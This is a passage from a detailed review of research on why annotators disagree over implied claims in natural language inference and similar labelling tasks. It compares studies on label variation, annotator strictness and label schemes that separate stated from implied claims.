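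Some annotators may not notice that they are adding anything to the text. Chaffin (1979), drawing on earlier work by Richard Harris and Gregory Monaco, among others, distinguishes necessary inferences, which depend on knowledge of the language, from invited inferences, which depend on knowledge of the world. "The karate champion hit the cinder block" invites the inference that the block broke. A writer could cancel that inference by adding "but did not break it", just as Sophie could take back what "I am too tired" implies.

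Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, showed 120 people 60 sentences of this kind, in Portuguese, for four and a half seconds each. The participants then saw the sentences again with a word missing and had to fill it in. Those who had tried to memorize the sentences, solving a sum after each one, supplied the implied word ("broke") 49 percent of the time and the original or a synonym ("hit") 20 percent of the time. Those who had pictured each scene, with five seconds free to do so, supplied the implied word 36 percent of the time and the original or a synonym 41 percent of the time.

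Chan and McDermott (2006), in *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, found evidence that participants who write "broke" are not guessing. They asked people whether they remembered a word, simply knew it or were guessing. People who wrongly believed they had heard that a shelf "broke", when the word in the sentence was "weakened", described the same experience as people with accurate memories.

These experiments tested memory, whereas an annotator can look back at the passage, and their sentences were written to invite one particular inference. Still, they suggest that some of the 63 annotators who chose "entailed" for Sir James took the nod as agreement while reading and didn't notice that the passage never stated it. Others may have noticed and chosen the same label because they decided the inference was good enough, and the label alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

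### Claims tied to a specific remark

Several of these examples suggest that annotators agree more when something definite in the passage supports an implied claim. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in conversations between customers and call centres. They work for Cresta, whose software analyses such conversations and writes one-sentence findings like "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Most of these findings are implied claims, because customers seldom state their reasons so neatly. The published dataset uses artificial conversations modelled on real ones.

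When two annotators judged the claims without guidance, their kappa was 0.28. Shin and colleagues then wrote instructions that break each claim into parts. Annotators look for explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist, but may accept implied evidence for descriptions, feelings and preferences. They then check separately whether the conversation supports the relation between the parts, here that the customer chose the plan because of the dentist. A claim fails if any part of it fails. With these instructions, kappa rose to 0.58.

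The annotators then discussed the remaining disagreements. They had agreed that a customer was satisfied with a plan when the customer replied "That's great news!" on hearing that it covered a certain doctor. The remark clearly implies satisfaction, though the customer never mentions it.

Annotators split over a claim that a customer was frustrated. The customer was "concerned" because an insurance card had not arrived. Some annotators thought this concern could amount to frustration, while others thought the claim went beyond the evidence. They also split over whether another customer had chosen a plan for its comprehensive coverage. That customer was happy with the coverage but was also moving house, which could have been the real reason.

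Shin and colleagues conclude that annotators can agree on an implied claim if a specific message supports it, and that they disagree when they have to rely on their own assumptions. They excluded 31 disputed claims about feelings and 53 about relations such as cause, and kappa was 0.82 on the remaining 410. Removing disputed claims was bound to raise agreement, so the earlier rise to 0.58 is better evidence of the instructions' effect.

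The explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing which claims had caused disagreement. A stronger test would have one group predict from the conversations alone which claims lack a supporting message, then check whether a second group splits on those claims. Support is also a matter of degree. Sir James's nod is specific evidence, but 35 of 100 annotators still didn't consider it enough. "That's great news!" is a much clearer sign of satisfaction than a nod is of agreement.

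### Negation and quantifiers as a rival explanation

Annotators may disagree mainly because some sentences are logically difficult. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark, so replacing "dogs" with a more general word is safe. With "no", the replacement must be more specific. "No dogs bark" entails that no puppies bark, but not that no animals do. An annotator who only checks whether the claim is a more general version of the passage will get such items wrong and disagree with a more careful annotator.

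Choi tested this on 3,113 items from SNLI and MultiNLI, each with 100 labels. A program searched the sentences for negation, quantifiers such as "most" and "few", and other words that affect which inferences are valid. It then sorted the claims into four groups by whether they contained words that reverse the usual direction of inference, words that block inference in both directions, both types, or neither.

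Claims with such words attracted slightly more disagreement, but the four groups accounted for only 3.3 to 3.6 percent of the variation in entropy between items. A model that used 20 features of the passage and claim accounted for 5 percent on items it was not trained on. Using features like these to pick the more disputed of two items, one with above-average disagreement and one with below-average, would give the right answer about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

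Whether an item came from SNLI or MultiNLI mattered much more than whether it contained logical words. In a model that included both factors, the collection made a difference of about a quarter of a bit of entropy, and the logical words only about 0.03 bits. Such words can also be present without being the main problem. The papyrus claim contains "only", which the program would have flagged, but its annotators were divided over what "some" suggests.

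This is fairly strong evidence that logical difficulty is not the main reason some disputed items are more disputed than others. It is weaker evidence about why items become disputed in the first place, because all 3,113 items, like those in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample, had only three of five original votes for the winning label. A sample without easy items cannot show whether negation often turns an easy item into a disputed one.

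The program also worked from a list of words, without analysing how they combine. When Choi checked a sample by hand, about one in nine of the flagged claims contained no relevant word. Choi measured only the logical features, so the remaining 95 percent or so of the variation could come from implied meaning, but also from vague words, unclear references or differences between annotators.

### Detecting ambiguity before labelling

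Jayaweera and Dorr want NLI systems to identify the source of a disagreement before they choose a label. The system would first decide whether the passage or claim is ambiguous and, if so, in what way. It would then write a separate version for each interpretation and label each one. For the stadium, it could write one claim that the stadium holds few people for a stadium and another that it holds few people in absolute terms. The passage would probably entail the first and contradict the second, and a user would learn more from both labels than from either alone.

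They focus on ambiguity in the sentences themselves because they consider it the most reliable sign of a real difference in interpretation. Better instructions can fix a gap in the guidelines, and some annotator habits are simply mistakes, but an ambiguous sentence remains ambiguous whoever labels it. They also point out that a fact-checking system that detected an ambiguous claim could warn readers that the claim might mislead them.

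The three classes overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, uses a similar division into data, task and annotator factors and notes that they can interact. Jiang and de Marneffe place the Sir James example under sentence meaning, but the instructions could settle much of that disagreement by stating how certain an inference has to be. They place time reference under the instructions, so Jayaweera and Dorr set it aside. Yet "used to be named after Corbett" is a good candidate for Jayaweera and Dorr's method, since a system could easily write one version about the past and another about the present.

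Rewriting works less well for Sir James. The story leaves unclear what he thinks, so changing "nodded" to "nodded in agreement" would add a fact.

Jiang and de Marneffe suggest a related distinction in what the label percentages measure. When the uncertainty is about the world, the 63 percent figure for "entailed" may reflect how probable an individual reader thinks it is that Sir James agrees. When the uncertainty is about what a sentence means, the percentages show how many people chose each interpretation, and each person may have been sure of their choice.

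The counts alone can't show which of these is happening. Jiang and de Marneffe built models that predict which labels annotators will give an item, but the models do not identify the cause of disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest letting annotators choose several labels, use a slider or explain their answers. According to Jayaweera and Dorr, as of 2025 there was no established method for separating ambiguity from other sources of disagreement, and no NLI dataset with labels for types of ambiguity.

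## Whether the disagreement is error or a lasting difference between readers

Of the 100 annotators who read the Sir James passage, 35 chose neutral, which is wrong according to the answer key. A benchmark can safely ignore these labels if the annotators misread the passage or clicked the wrong button, but if they had a sound reason, ignoring them leaves out a legitimate reading. Researchers call a label an annotation error when the reason for it is invalid, and they call it human label variation when people give the same item different labels, each for a valid reason.

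Collecting more labels can partly test whether a disagreement is error or a lasting difference between readers. Suppose an item has one right answer and each annotator misses it 8 percent of the time, about as often as Nie and colleagues' annotators missed easy check questions. About 5 percent of such items would still get a 3–2 vote from five annotators by chance. With 100 labels, about 92 would be right and the apparent split would vanish. If readers really differ, a new group should split in roughly the same proportions as the first.

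A split may recur for reasons other than a lasting difference between readers. Many people may make the same mistake, such as taking repeated words for a paraphrase, or the item may be so confusing that they guess. Each reader may also be torn and might answer differently next week. The test can therefore show that collecting more votes will not remove a disagreement, but researchers have to ask readers for their reasons to learn whether both sides have good ones.

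### A hundred labels instead of five

Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items whose gold label had received only three of the five original votes. The majority of the new labels differed from the gold label on 25 percent of the SNLI items and 32 percent of the MultiNLI items. Those items make up 3.8 percent of the SNLI development set and 5.1 percent of the MultiNLI development set, and the totals would be higher if a new majority also differed from the gold label on other items.

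Some of the original splits mostly disappeared when 100 new annotators labeled the same items. One passage describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the claim is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three for entailed and two for neutral, but 93 of the new annotators chose neutral. In another passage, a man sees someone's hands "cocking back" a pair of pistols, and the claim is that he saw that person preparing to fire. The gold label was neutral, but 94 of the new annotators chose entailed. Both results look like one prevailing answer with a few errors, and in both cases the original five-vote label was different from that answer.

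Other splits remained. Half of 100 annotators read a passage about a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached and accepted the claim that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", while the other half chose neutral. Carelessness is an unlikely cause because Nie and colleagues screened their workers. About 40 percent of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and the researchers later blocked 14 percent of workers for missing too many checks. An error rate of 8 percent on easy items could explain the seven dissenters on the headphones item, but it could explain 50 on the parachute item only if that item is far more confusing.

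The better evidence comes from a second round of labeling, in which Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels from new annotators for each of 200 items per collection. They compared the two groups by Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two label distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. The average distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI. By comparison, guessing that the labels would be equally common on every item gave distances of 0.38 and 0.30. Two random samples of 100 people from a single population would differ by roughly 0.06, so the second group split almost exactly as the first had.

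The majority label was also more stable with 100 votes. The majorities from two groups of 100 matched on 94 percent of the SNLI items and 86 percent of the MultiNLI items, while the second group's majority matched the original gold label on only 77.5 and 66 percent, respectively. But when votes are split almost evenly between labels, no practical number of votes will settle which label is ahead.

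In a small pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed SNLI items. Agreement among five people was therefore a good sign of agreement among 50, though not a guarantee.

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, included 12 MultiNLI items with five matching votes as attention checks, intending to drop any annotator who gave a different label. But annotators varied systematically on these items too, and gave legitimate explanations for their answers, so the planned check would have removed careful people for disagreeing with the key.

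### One peak or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used their slider ratings to test whether raters were scattered around one answer or gathered around two. After they dropped unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 of their 500 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each person's ratings, since some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

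For every pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which represents noise around one true answer. A hard item can have a wide curve, but its centre is still the answer. The second was a mixture, which could use several bell curves if the ratings seemed to form several clusters. The researchers then checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability. If an extra cluster had appeared in the fitted ratings only by chance, the mixture would predict the unseen ratings worse.

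For most pairs, a single curve predicted the unseen ratings as well as a mixture of curves did. Where the two models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. For 20 percent of pairs, the mixture had a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Few pairs had more than two sizeable clusters. In one of the divided pairs, raters disagreed about how far the phrase "confess that" commits a reader to believing that the confessed event happened.

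Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They built ProbCOPA, a set of 210 short inferences that are more or less likely but never certain. For example, one passage says that a drought occurred in the region, and two claims about it are that the crops perished and that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each claim's likelihood from 0 to 100.

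The ratings for a single claim were often widely spread, but they almost always had one peak. Kamath and colleagues used Silverman's test to check for more than one peak and found no convincing evidence of this for any item. The spread was smallest for claims that people thought very likely or very unlikely. People never closely agreed that a claim was moderately likely.

These results recurred, as the splits in the label data did. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and the distributions did not differ significantly. Average ratings from another 30 people, who saw slightly different instructions, correlated at 0.97 with the originals. A wide spread of opinion can therefore be as reproducible as a division into two groups.

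The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because their items differ. In ProbCOPA, what happened is clear, and readers only have to estimate what followed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs come from existing inference datasets, where readers may also disagree about what a word means or whether two sentences describe the same scene. Such questions tend to have a few distinct answers, and readers who choose different ones will give ratings far apart. Kamath and colleagues explain the contrast the same way.

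The sliders also measured slightly different things. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski told raters to use the centre when the passage gave no reason to judge a claim either way, such as a claim about the hair colour of a woman on a beach. Their slider therefore worked somewhat like the three usual labels, and Kamath and colleagues note that hardly any of its ratings fell between the middle and either end. The ProbCOPA slider had a guide to what each range of likelihood meant, and people used much more of the scale.

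The statistical tests can also err in opposite directions. A mixture can use a second bell curve to fit ratings that have only one peak but are lopsided or bunched at one end of the scale. Some of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 20 percent may be of this kind. Silverman's test rejects a single peak only when the evidence against it is strong, so with fewer than 30 ratings it could easily miss a small second group. The 20 percent is therefore a rough figure, and the finding of no second peaks in ProbCOPA is probably a slight undercount.

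Readers' estimates can form a single broad peak and still produce a disputed label. Suppose their estimates of the chance that Sir James agrees are spread evenly between 60 and 90 percent, and everyone chooses "entailed" at 70 percent or above. Two thirds would choose "entailed" and one third "neutral", close to the real split of 63 to 35, even though the readers don't fall into two camps and nobody has misread anything.

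### More context, or a picture

If missing context causes disagreement, a longer passage should reduce it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made each claim by replacing one word in a sentence with a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some raters saw only the original word and its replacement, some saw the original sentence and the claim, and others saw the whole paragraph before the claim.

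Disagreement rose as raters saw more text. The average variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When raters read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards "contradicted" and a smaller group stayed near neutral.

Longer texts are also more tiring, and tired raters would give more scattered answers even if they understood the text in the same way. Random scatter should not produce separate clusters, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much better a mixture of curves fit the ratings than a single curve. The improvement was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs. Readers therefore did seem to divide more over sentences than over words, but the further rise in variance for paragraphs could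 be due to fatigue. Their explanation for the division is that people share default meanings for single words but have fewer shared habits for working out what a writer is implying.

These paragraphs were the ones around each sentence, and nobody had chosen them to resolve a particular doubt. A sentence stating that Sir James smiled and said "Quite so" would surely help. The experiment is evidence only against the idea that more text will reduce disagreement whatever it contains.

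A photograph is a stronger test because it can show what a caption leaves out. SNLI's passages are photo captions, so for *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) could compare judgments of the same claim with and without the photo. They had five people judge the claims in 225 items with the gold label neutral, first against the caption and later against the photo. The same five people judged both versions, so any change in the judgments could not come from a change of annotators.

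Average disagreement barely moved. Mean entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Individual items changed a great deal, however:

| Change from caption to photo | Items, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount of disagreement, but between different labels or in different shares | 22 |
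| Unanimous both times, but for a different label | 27 |
| No change in the votes | 28 |

On average, a little under half of the votes would have to change to turn one label distribution into the other. Part of this comes from how Riedler and colleagues chose the items. They picked equal numbers of items whose photo versions earlier annotators had labelled entailed, neutral and contradicted, so many labels were likely to change. With five votes, one person's change of mind is also enough to put an item in the first or second row.

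Neither point explains why disagreement did not fall overall. Riedler and colleagues suggest that a photo settles some questions but raises others, since it contains details that people interpret differently. If a caption mentions a man but not his mood, the claim that he is happy is plainly neutral. People who see a photo of his face may disagree about whether he is happy.

### Strict and lenient annotators

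Some people may simply demand more evidence than others before they accept any implied claim. A study of French court decisions shows how much difference this can make, even among specialists. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, wanted to find passages in which a court applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. Three of the researchers, all with training in French civil law, served as the experts. Two of them judged 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage and an article:

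| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| First expert: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

The two experts agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6 percent. The first expert said yes to 50 percent of the pairs and the second to 67 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.33.

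The second expert said yes 173 more times than the first, so they had to disagree on at least 173 pairs, about half of the 339 disputes. Leniency was not the only difference, because on 83 pairs the first expert, though generally stricter, saw an application of the law that the second did not.

The third expert ruled on the 339 disputed pairs and answered no to 92.6 percent of them. Floro and colleagues report that these rulings matched the first expert's answers 73.5 percent of the time, and take this as a sign that the first expert read more restrictively. But their figures imply that the third expert rejected 74 of the 83 pairs that only the first had accepted. The third expert was therefore stricter on the disputed pairs than either colleague. The final key has 450 yeses, whereas the first expert's answers alone would have given 508 and the second's 681.

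Many of the disputes were about whether a passage only stated facts or also applied a legal rule. In one, a court found that a garage had not shown it was permanently without electricity and so had no right to withhold what it owed. The first expert saw only a finding of fact, but the other two recognised the Civil Code's rule that one party may refuse to perform a contract if the other's failure is "sufficiently serious". By the third expert's count, 43 percent of the disputed passages only described facts or one side's claims.

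The pairs were also unusually hard. Floro and colleagues had kept only those that OpenAI's o3 model classified as implicit applications, and more than half of these turned out not to be. When the first two experts labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, they disagreed on only two. A reader's strictness matters most in borderline cases, which make up most of this collection.

AI systems also had trouble with the disputed pairs. Among pairs with the answer no, the best system, which combined four language models, wrongly answered yes on 14.3 percent of the disputed pairs and 8.4 percent of the others. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of its 66 wrong yes answers, but this was partly because the third expert answered no so often that disputed pairs made up 56 percent of all pairs with the answer no.

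Seven of the nine individual models that Floro and colleagues tested this way showed a significant difference in the same direction. Models would do worse on disputed pairs if the law were ambiguous there, but also if the key were less reliable, so this result does not show whether the disputes are real differences or errors. Floro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which they are.

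Researchers can separate a person's strictness from an item's difficulty only if the same people judge many items more than once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset of this kind, VariErr. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

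Chew and colleagues estimated how much the verdicts depended on the item, the person who wrote the label, the person judging it, and the pairing of writer and judge. On a typical item, a typical judge accepted about 90 percent of labels. By their estimates, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 77 percent, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average would accept about 97 percent. Verdicts varied almost as much between items as between judges, and hardly depended on who had written the label.

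They also found that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. These pairs may have understood the sentences in similar ways. But four of the 16 combinations are people judging their own labels, and a tendency to agree with oneself would produce part of the same pattern. Chew and colleagues add that two people may agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on word overlap.

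In VariErr, annotators differ in how strict they are, and these differences last across many items. But some items are hard for everyone, and annotators are not perfectly consistent from one round to the next. With only four annotators, the estimate of how much people differ in general is also very uncertain. The conclusion that VariErr fits several coherent readings better than a single truth with noise is therefore stronger than the data support.

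### Annotators' own doubts

If disagreement came mostly from people who were unsure, a benchmark designer could find the disputed items by asking annotators how confident they were. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) collected similar information while testing a method for tracing unsupported statements in AI-written text. Five people checked 560 claims from AI-written answers against collections of news articles. A claim counted as supported if the articles stated it or strongly implied it. The annotators could mark any label as uncertain and were told they would not be penalised for it.

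Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56 percent of claims that nobody had marked as uncertain, and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson compare this with AmbiFC, an earlier fact-checking dataset with much shorter texts, where alpha was 0.55 for labels given with certainty and 0.21 for the others.

Doubt is therefore a useful but incomplete warning sign of disagreement. People also disagreed about claims on which all of them felt sure, where alpha was 0.68, well short of full agreement. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims and attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence.

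The confidence scores that Riedler and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 6, annotators' confidence averaged 5.39 when all five agreed about a caption and 4.67 when they split three to two, so people who disagreed were still fairly sure of their answers. In ProbCOPA, people took somewhat longer over the claims with the widest spread of ratings, though the correlation was only 0.31. This is some evidence against carelessness, because a careless rater would have no reason to slow down on those claims in particular.

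Estimating how much disagreement is plain error requires checking the labels one by one. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, did this for a related task, in which annotators decide how two neighbouring sentences are connected when no word like "because" or "although" marks the connection. They examined 300 labels that three people had given to the same 100 pairs of sentences.

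| Assessment of the label | Share of 300 labels |
|---|---|
| Matches at least one other annotator's | 35% |
| Differs because the text is ambiguous | 31% |
| Differs because the sentences are complex or a cue is easy to miss | 15% |
| Differs because of an error | 11% |
| Differs because of the task's design | 8% |

Of the labels that no other annotator chose, about half reflected real ambiguity and one in six was an error. These proportions may not carry over to NLI, because the annotators chose among 29 kinds of connection instead of NLI's three labels. Yung and colleagues also had to infer the annotators' reasons, and may have judged a label to be an error because they didn't think of the argument for it. Errors that two annotators shared would have counted as agreement.

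A model trained to predict each annotator's choices in the larger dataset learned one annotator's preference for contrasts and another's for causes. It did much worse with two others, who often answered that the sentences had no direct connection. These two seemed to give that answer whenever a pair was difficult, which is harder to predict than a settled preference.

"Neutral" could be used the same way in NLI, since someone who cannot decide what Sir James thinks may well choose the label for claims the passage leaves open. Some of the 35 neutral votes may therefore have come from people who were undecided.

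## Labels that separate stated from implied claims

An annotator who thinks Sir James probably agrees has to choose between "entailed" and "neutral", and neither label records that the claim is implied. Several research teams have given implied claims their own label. This might end the disagreement between two annotators who understand the nod in the same way and differ only over what to call the inference.

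In *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019), Lavee, Orbach and colleagues happened upon separate labels for stated and implied claims while working on Project Debater, an IBM system that debates people and therefore has to recognize an opponent's arguments. They recorded 400 speeches and asked annotators which claims from a list each speaker had made. At first the only labels were "mentioned" and "not mentioned", and annotators often disagreed about claims that a speaker had only alluded to. For example, one speaker argued that people have a right not to vote and that nobody should penalize them for using it. Annotators disagreed about whether this amounted to the claim that compulsory voting is undemocratic.

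The team then split "mentioned" into "explicit" and "implicit", but still counted a claim as mentioned if the two labels together received most of its seven annotators' votes. Of 4,882 pairs of speeches and claims, 34.7 percent counted as mentioned, and only 5.6 percent of all pairs had more explicit votes than implicit ones. About five in six of the mentioned claims were therefore implied.

Once the labels are merged, disputes between "explicit" and "implicit" no longer matter, but annotators can still disagree about whether an allusion counts at all. Average kappa on the merged labels was 0.44. Lavee and colleagues give no figure for the original two labels, so the gain from the extra label is unknown.

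Their guidelines count a claim as implicit if an annotator can deduce it from the speaker's argument without "an extra logical step". For example, a speaker who says that drug users without a needle exchange will share dirty needles and spread HIV implicitly agrees that needle exchanges could reduce disease. However, saying that international aid has problems but is still valuable doesn't count as implicit agreement that we should fix aid instead of ending it. Both inferences seem to take a small step, and the guidelines don't explain how to tell an acceptable step from an extra one.

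### Two questions and four labels

*Entailed Between the Lines*, a paper by a Google DeepMind team, introduces the INLI (Implied NLI) dataset. Annotators decide whether a reader can infer a claim from the passage and, if so, whether the inference goes beyond the wording and grammar. If it does, they label the claim an "implied entailment"; if not, an "explicit entailment". Claims that a reader can't infer are neutral or contradicted, as in ordinary NLI.

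In one passage, a cashier asks whether Alex has brought a bag, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and replies that he needs to buy one. The claim that Alex needs to buy a bag is stated. The claim that the shop doesn't provide free bags is implied. The claim that the cashier is middle-aged is neutral, and the claim that Alex remembered his bag is contradicted.

The language model Gemini-Pro wrote these claims. The team started with four existing datasets that recorded an implied meaning for each item, such as "no" for an indirect answer to an invitation. Gemini-Pro turned each item into a passage with an implied claim, then altered that claim to produce a stated, a neutral and a contradicted version. This produced 10,000 passages with four claims each. As in MultiNLI, every claim had a label before anyone judged it.

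The six researchers who created INLI checked a sample themselves. They first used the written instructions to label 16 practice pairs and discuss their answers. They then labelled 200 other pairs, 50 for each label, with three people on each pair. Fleiss's kappa was 0.711. At least two of the three chose the intended label for 48 of the 50 stated claims, 47 of the implied ones, 47 of the neutral ones and 45 of the contradicted ones. The team suggests the 94 percent for implied claims as an upper bound for models.

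This is good agreement for a scheme with four labels. The older dataset ANLI has a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 with three labels. But the majority figures leave out a fair amount of dissent. If the checkers used the four labels about equally often, chance agreement was 0.25, and a kappa of 0.711 means that two checkers gave the same label about 78 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.711 × 0.75). At least one of the three checkers would then have dissented on roughly 30 percent of the pairs.

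The checkers were also unusually likely to agree. All six were NLI experts who had written the definitions and had just discussed how to apply them. Gemini-Pro had written each claim to fit one label, which probably produces fewer borderline cases than ordinary text. The check shows that people who share a definition can apply it to such claims, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary readers would agree.

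One of the definitions also allows the same disagreement to recur. *Entailed Between the Lines* defines "inferable" in one place as "fully entailed", but its instructions for checkers describe it as "able to be reasonably inferred". Sir James's opinion is not fully entailed, but it can probably be reasonably inferred. Annotators can use the "implied" label only after deciding that a claim follows, which is the question they disagreed about originally.

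Readers could dispute the labels in INLI's own examples. In one, Teresa and Alicia are colleagues leaving work on a Friday. Teresa asks whether Alicia wants to hang out later, and Alicia answers, "I could do with a stiff drink." INLI labels the claim that Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa as implied, and the claim that Alicia would benefit from a night out as neutral. A reader could reasonably accept both claims, or accept neither because Alicia might prefer to drink at home. The team acknowledges that readers, especially those from different cultures, may disagree about whether an implied claim follows.

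### How reliable the line between stated and implied is

Two of the six researchers also sorted 80 entailed claims from four older datasets into stated and implied. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 across the datasets. It was 0.77 overall, so the new boundary was fairly clear, at least to these two experts.

The researchers were checking the classifier behind the estimate that implied claims make up 4 to 16 percent of the entailed pairs in those datasets. Their sample contained equal numbers of claims the classifier had labeled stated and implied. In the full datasets, however, it labeled the great majority stated, so even a low error rate among those would change the estimate considerably. The researchers agreed with the classifier on 89 percent of the MultiNLI claims in the sample. If 11 percent of the claims it labeled stated were really implied, the true share for MultiNLI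 would be about 14 percent instead of 3.7 percent.

Subject matter may also have helped the classifier. The team trained another model to choose among INLI's four labels from the claim alone, without the passage. It was right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did best on stated claims (73 percent), followed by implied ones (68 percent). The team attributes this to the half of the dataset about social norms, where stated claims tend not to mention norms but the other claims do. A classifier could therefore do well on INLI by recognizing the topic, without judging how a claim relates to its passage.

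The same doubt applies to what models learn from INLI. Models trained on older datasets recognized 50 to 71 percent of INLI's implied claims, but over 90 percent of its stated ones. Further training on INLI, with stated and implied claims merged as "entailed", raised one model's overall accuracy on INLI from 78 to 91 percent and hardly changed its scores on the older datasets. But a model trained only on INLI's conversations, with all four labels, scored 96.5 percent on other conversations and 69.5 percent on the passages about social norms, so part of what it had learned was specific to conversations.

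### Knowledge of language and knowledge of the world

INLI puts every kind of inference under one label. Ding and colleagues divide inferences by the knowledge they require. Their dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from AI-written summaries of documents, most of which fall under one of six labels:

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it | 61% |
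| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence but has no equivalent for some part of it | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | The document does not imply the sentence alone, but does when combined with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | The document does not imply the sentence even with outside knowledge, and does not contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | About 3% |
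| Ambiguous | Different interpretations lead to different labels | Under 1% |

A seventh label, No-Fact, is for sentences such as "would you like to learn more?"

In one example of implicit support, an article reports that Eugene, in the United States, was chosen to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka was for 2007. The summary adds that this was "not the first time". The article doesn't state this, but it must be true if the article is accurate.

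The summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six Masters victories takes more steps to label with the decision tree. An annotator first confirms that the sentence contains a fact and has only one reasonable interpretation, then looks for support in the article. The article mentions only his six green jackets, which by themselves neither imply six Masters victories nor contradict them. The annotator then searches the web and finds that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Together, the article and this fact imply the sentence, so the annotator labels it Out-Dependent and records the web address as evidence. If no reliable source had supplied the missing fact, the label would have been Fabricated.

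Under this scheme, a golf fan and someone who knows nothing about golf should both choose Out-Dependent, because the label no longer depends on what the annotator knows.

It works because a green jacket's meaning is plainly a fact about the world, but other cases are less clear. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of a language as part of every document, and they include pragmatics, the conventions by which people communicate more than their words literally mean. When Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", one annotator could label her refusal Implicitly-Supported because this is how English speakers decline. Another could label it Out-Dependent because the inference requires knowing that tired people tend to avoid parties, which is knowledge of the world. INLI describes the inference as logical reasoning, but its labels don't depend on that description.

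Both of these VeriGray labels also require logical implication, which an implicature never provides, since Sophie could still go to the party. The scheme therefore counts pragmatic knowledge as part of the document but has no clear label for the uncertain conclusions that this knowledge usually supports.

Sir James nods, but the passage doesn't logically imply that he finds the matter absurd. No web page will settle this, because he is a character in a novel and the doubt is about this particular nod. The claim is therefore Fabricated under the strict definition, just as a claim that he was wearing a red hat would be. A more lenient annotator might count the nod as a way of saying yes and choose Implicitly-Supported. Another might choose Ambiguous, although Ding and colleagues intend that label for ambiguous wording, such as "in 2007" where it could refer to either a protest or a factory's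 relocation.

Ding and colleagues report no agreement statistic for VeriGray. Two graduate students in language processing labelled the data after training and a quiz on difficult cases, and a second annotator reviewed each label. Five language models then flagged possible errors for the annotators to reconsider. Even so, the researchers thank a colleague for correcting dozens of mistakes. Careful definitions and review may well have produced good labels, but without two independent sets, nobody can tell how often the definitions alone lead people to the same answer.

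### Benign and questionable content

VeriGray takes its documents from FaithBench, whose annotators used the labels "benign" and "questionable" for borderline content in summaries. Bao and colleagues give examples of each. If the source reads "President Biden visited Japan", a summary that calls him Joe Biden is benign, since most readers know his first name. If a train was 2 hours and 45 minutes late, describing the delay as "almost 3 hours" is questionable.

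Ding and colleagues object that such labels depend on personal judgement. FaithBench's longer examples support the objection, because the annotators gave different labels to two inferences that seem about equally safe. One source describes *Finding Dory* only by naming its directors and screenwriters, and the annotators marked the word "film" in the summary as benign because a reader can infer it. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020. The annotators marked "cases of the disease" in that summary as unwanted because the source doesn't mention a disease and they thought a reader could not infer one with certainty.

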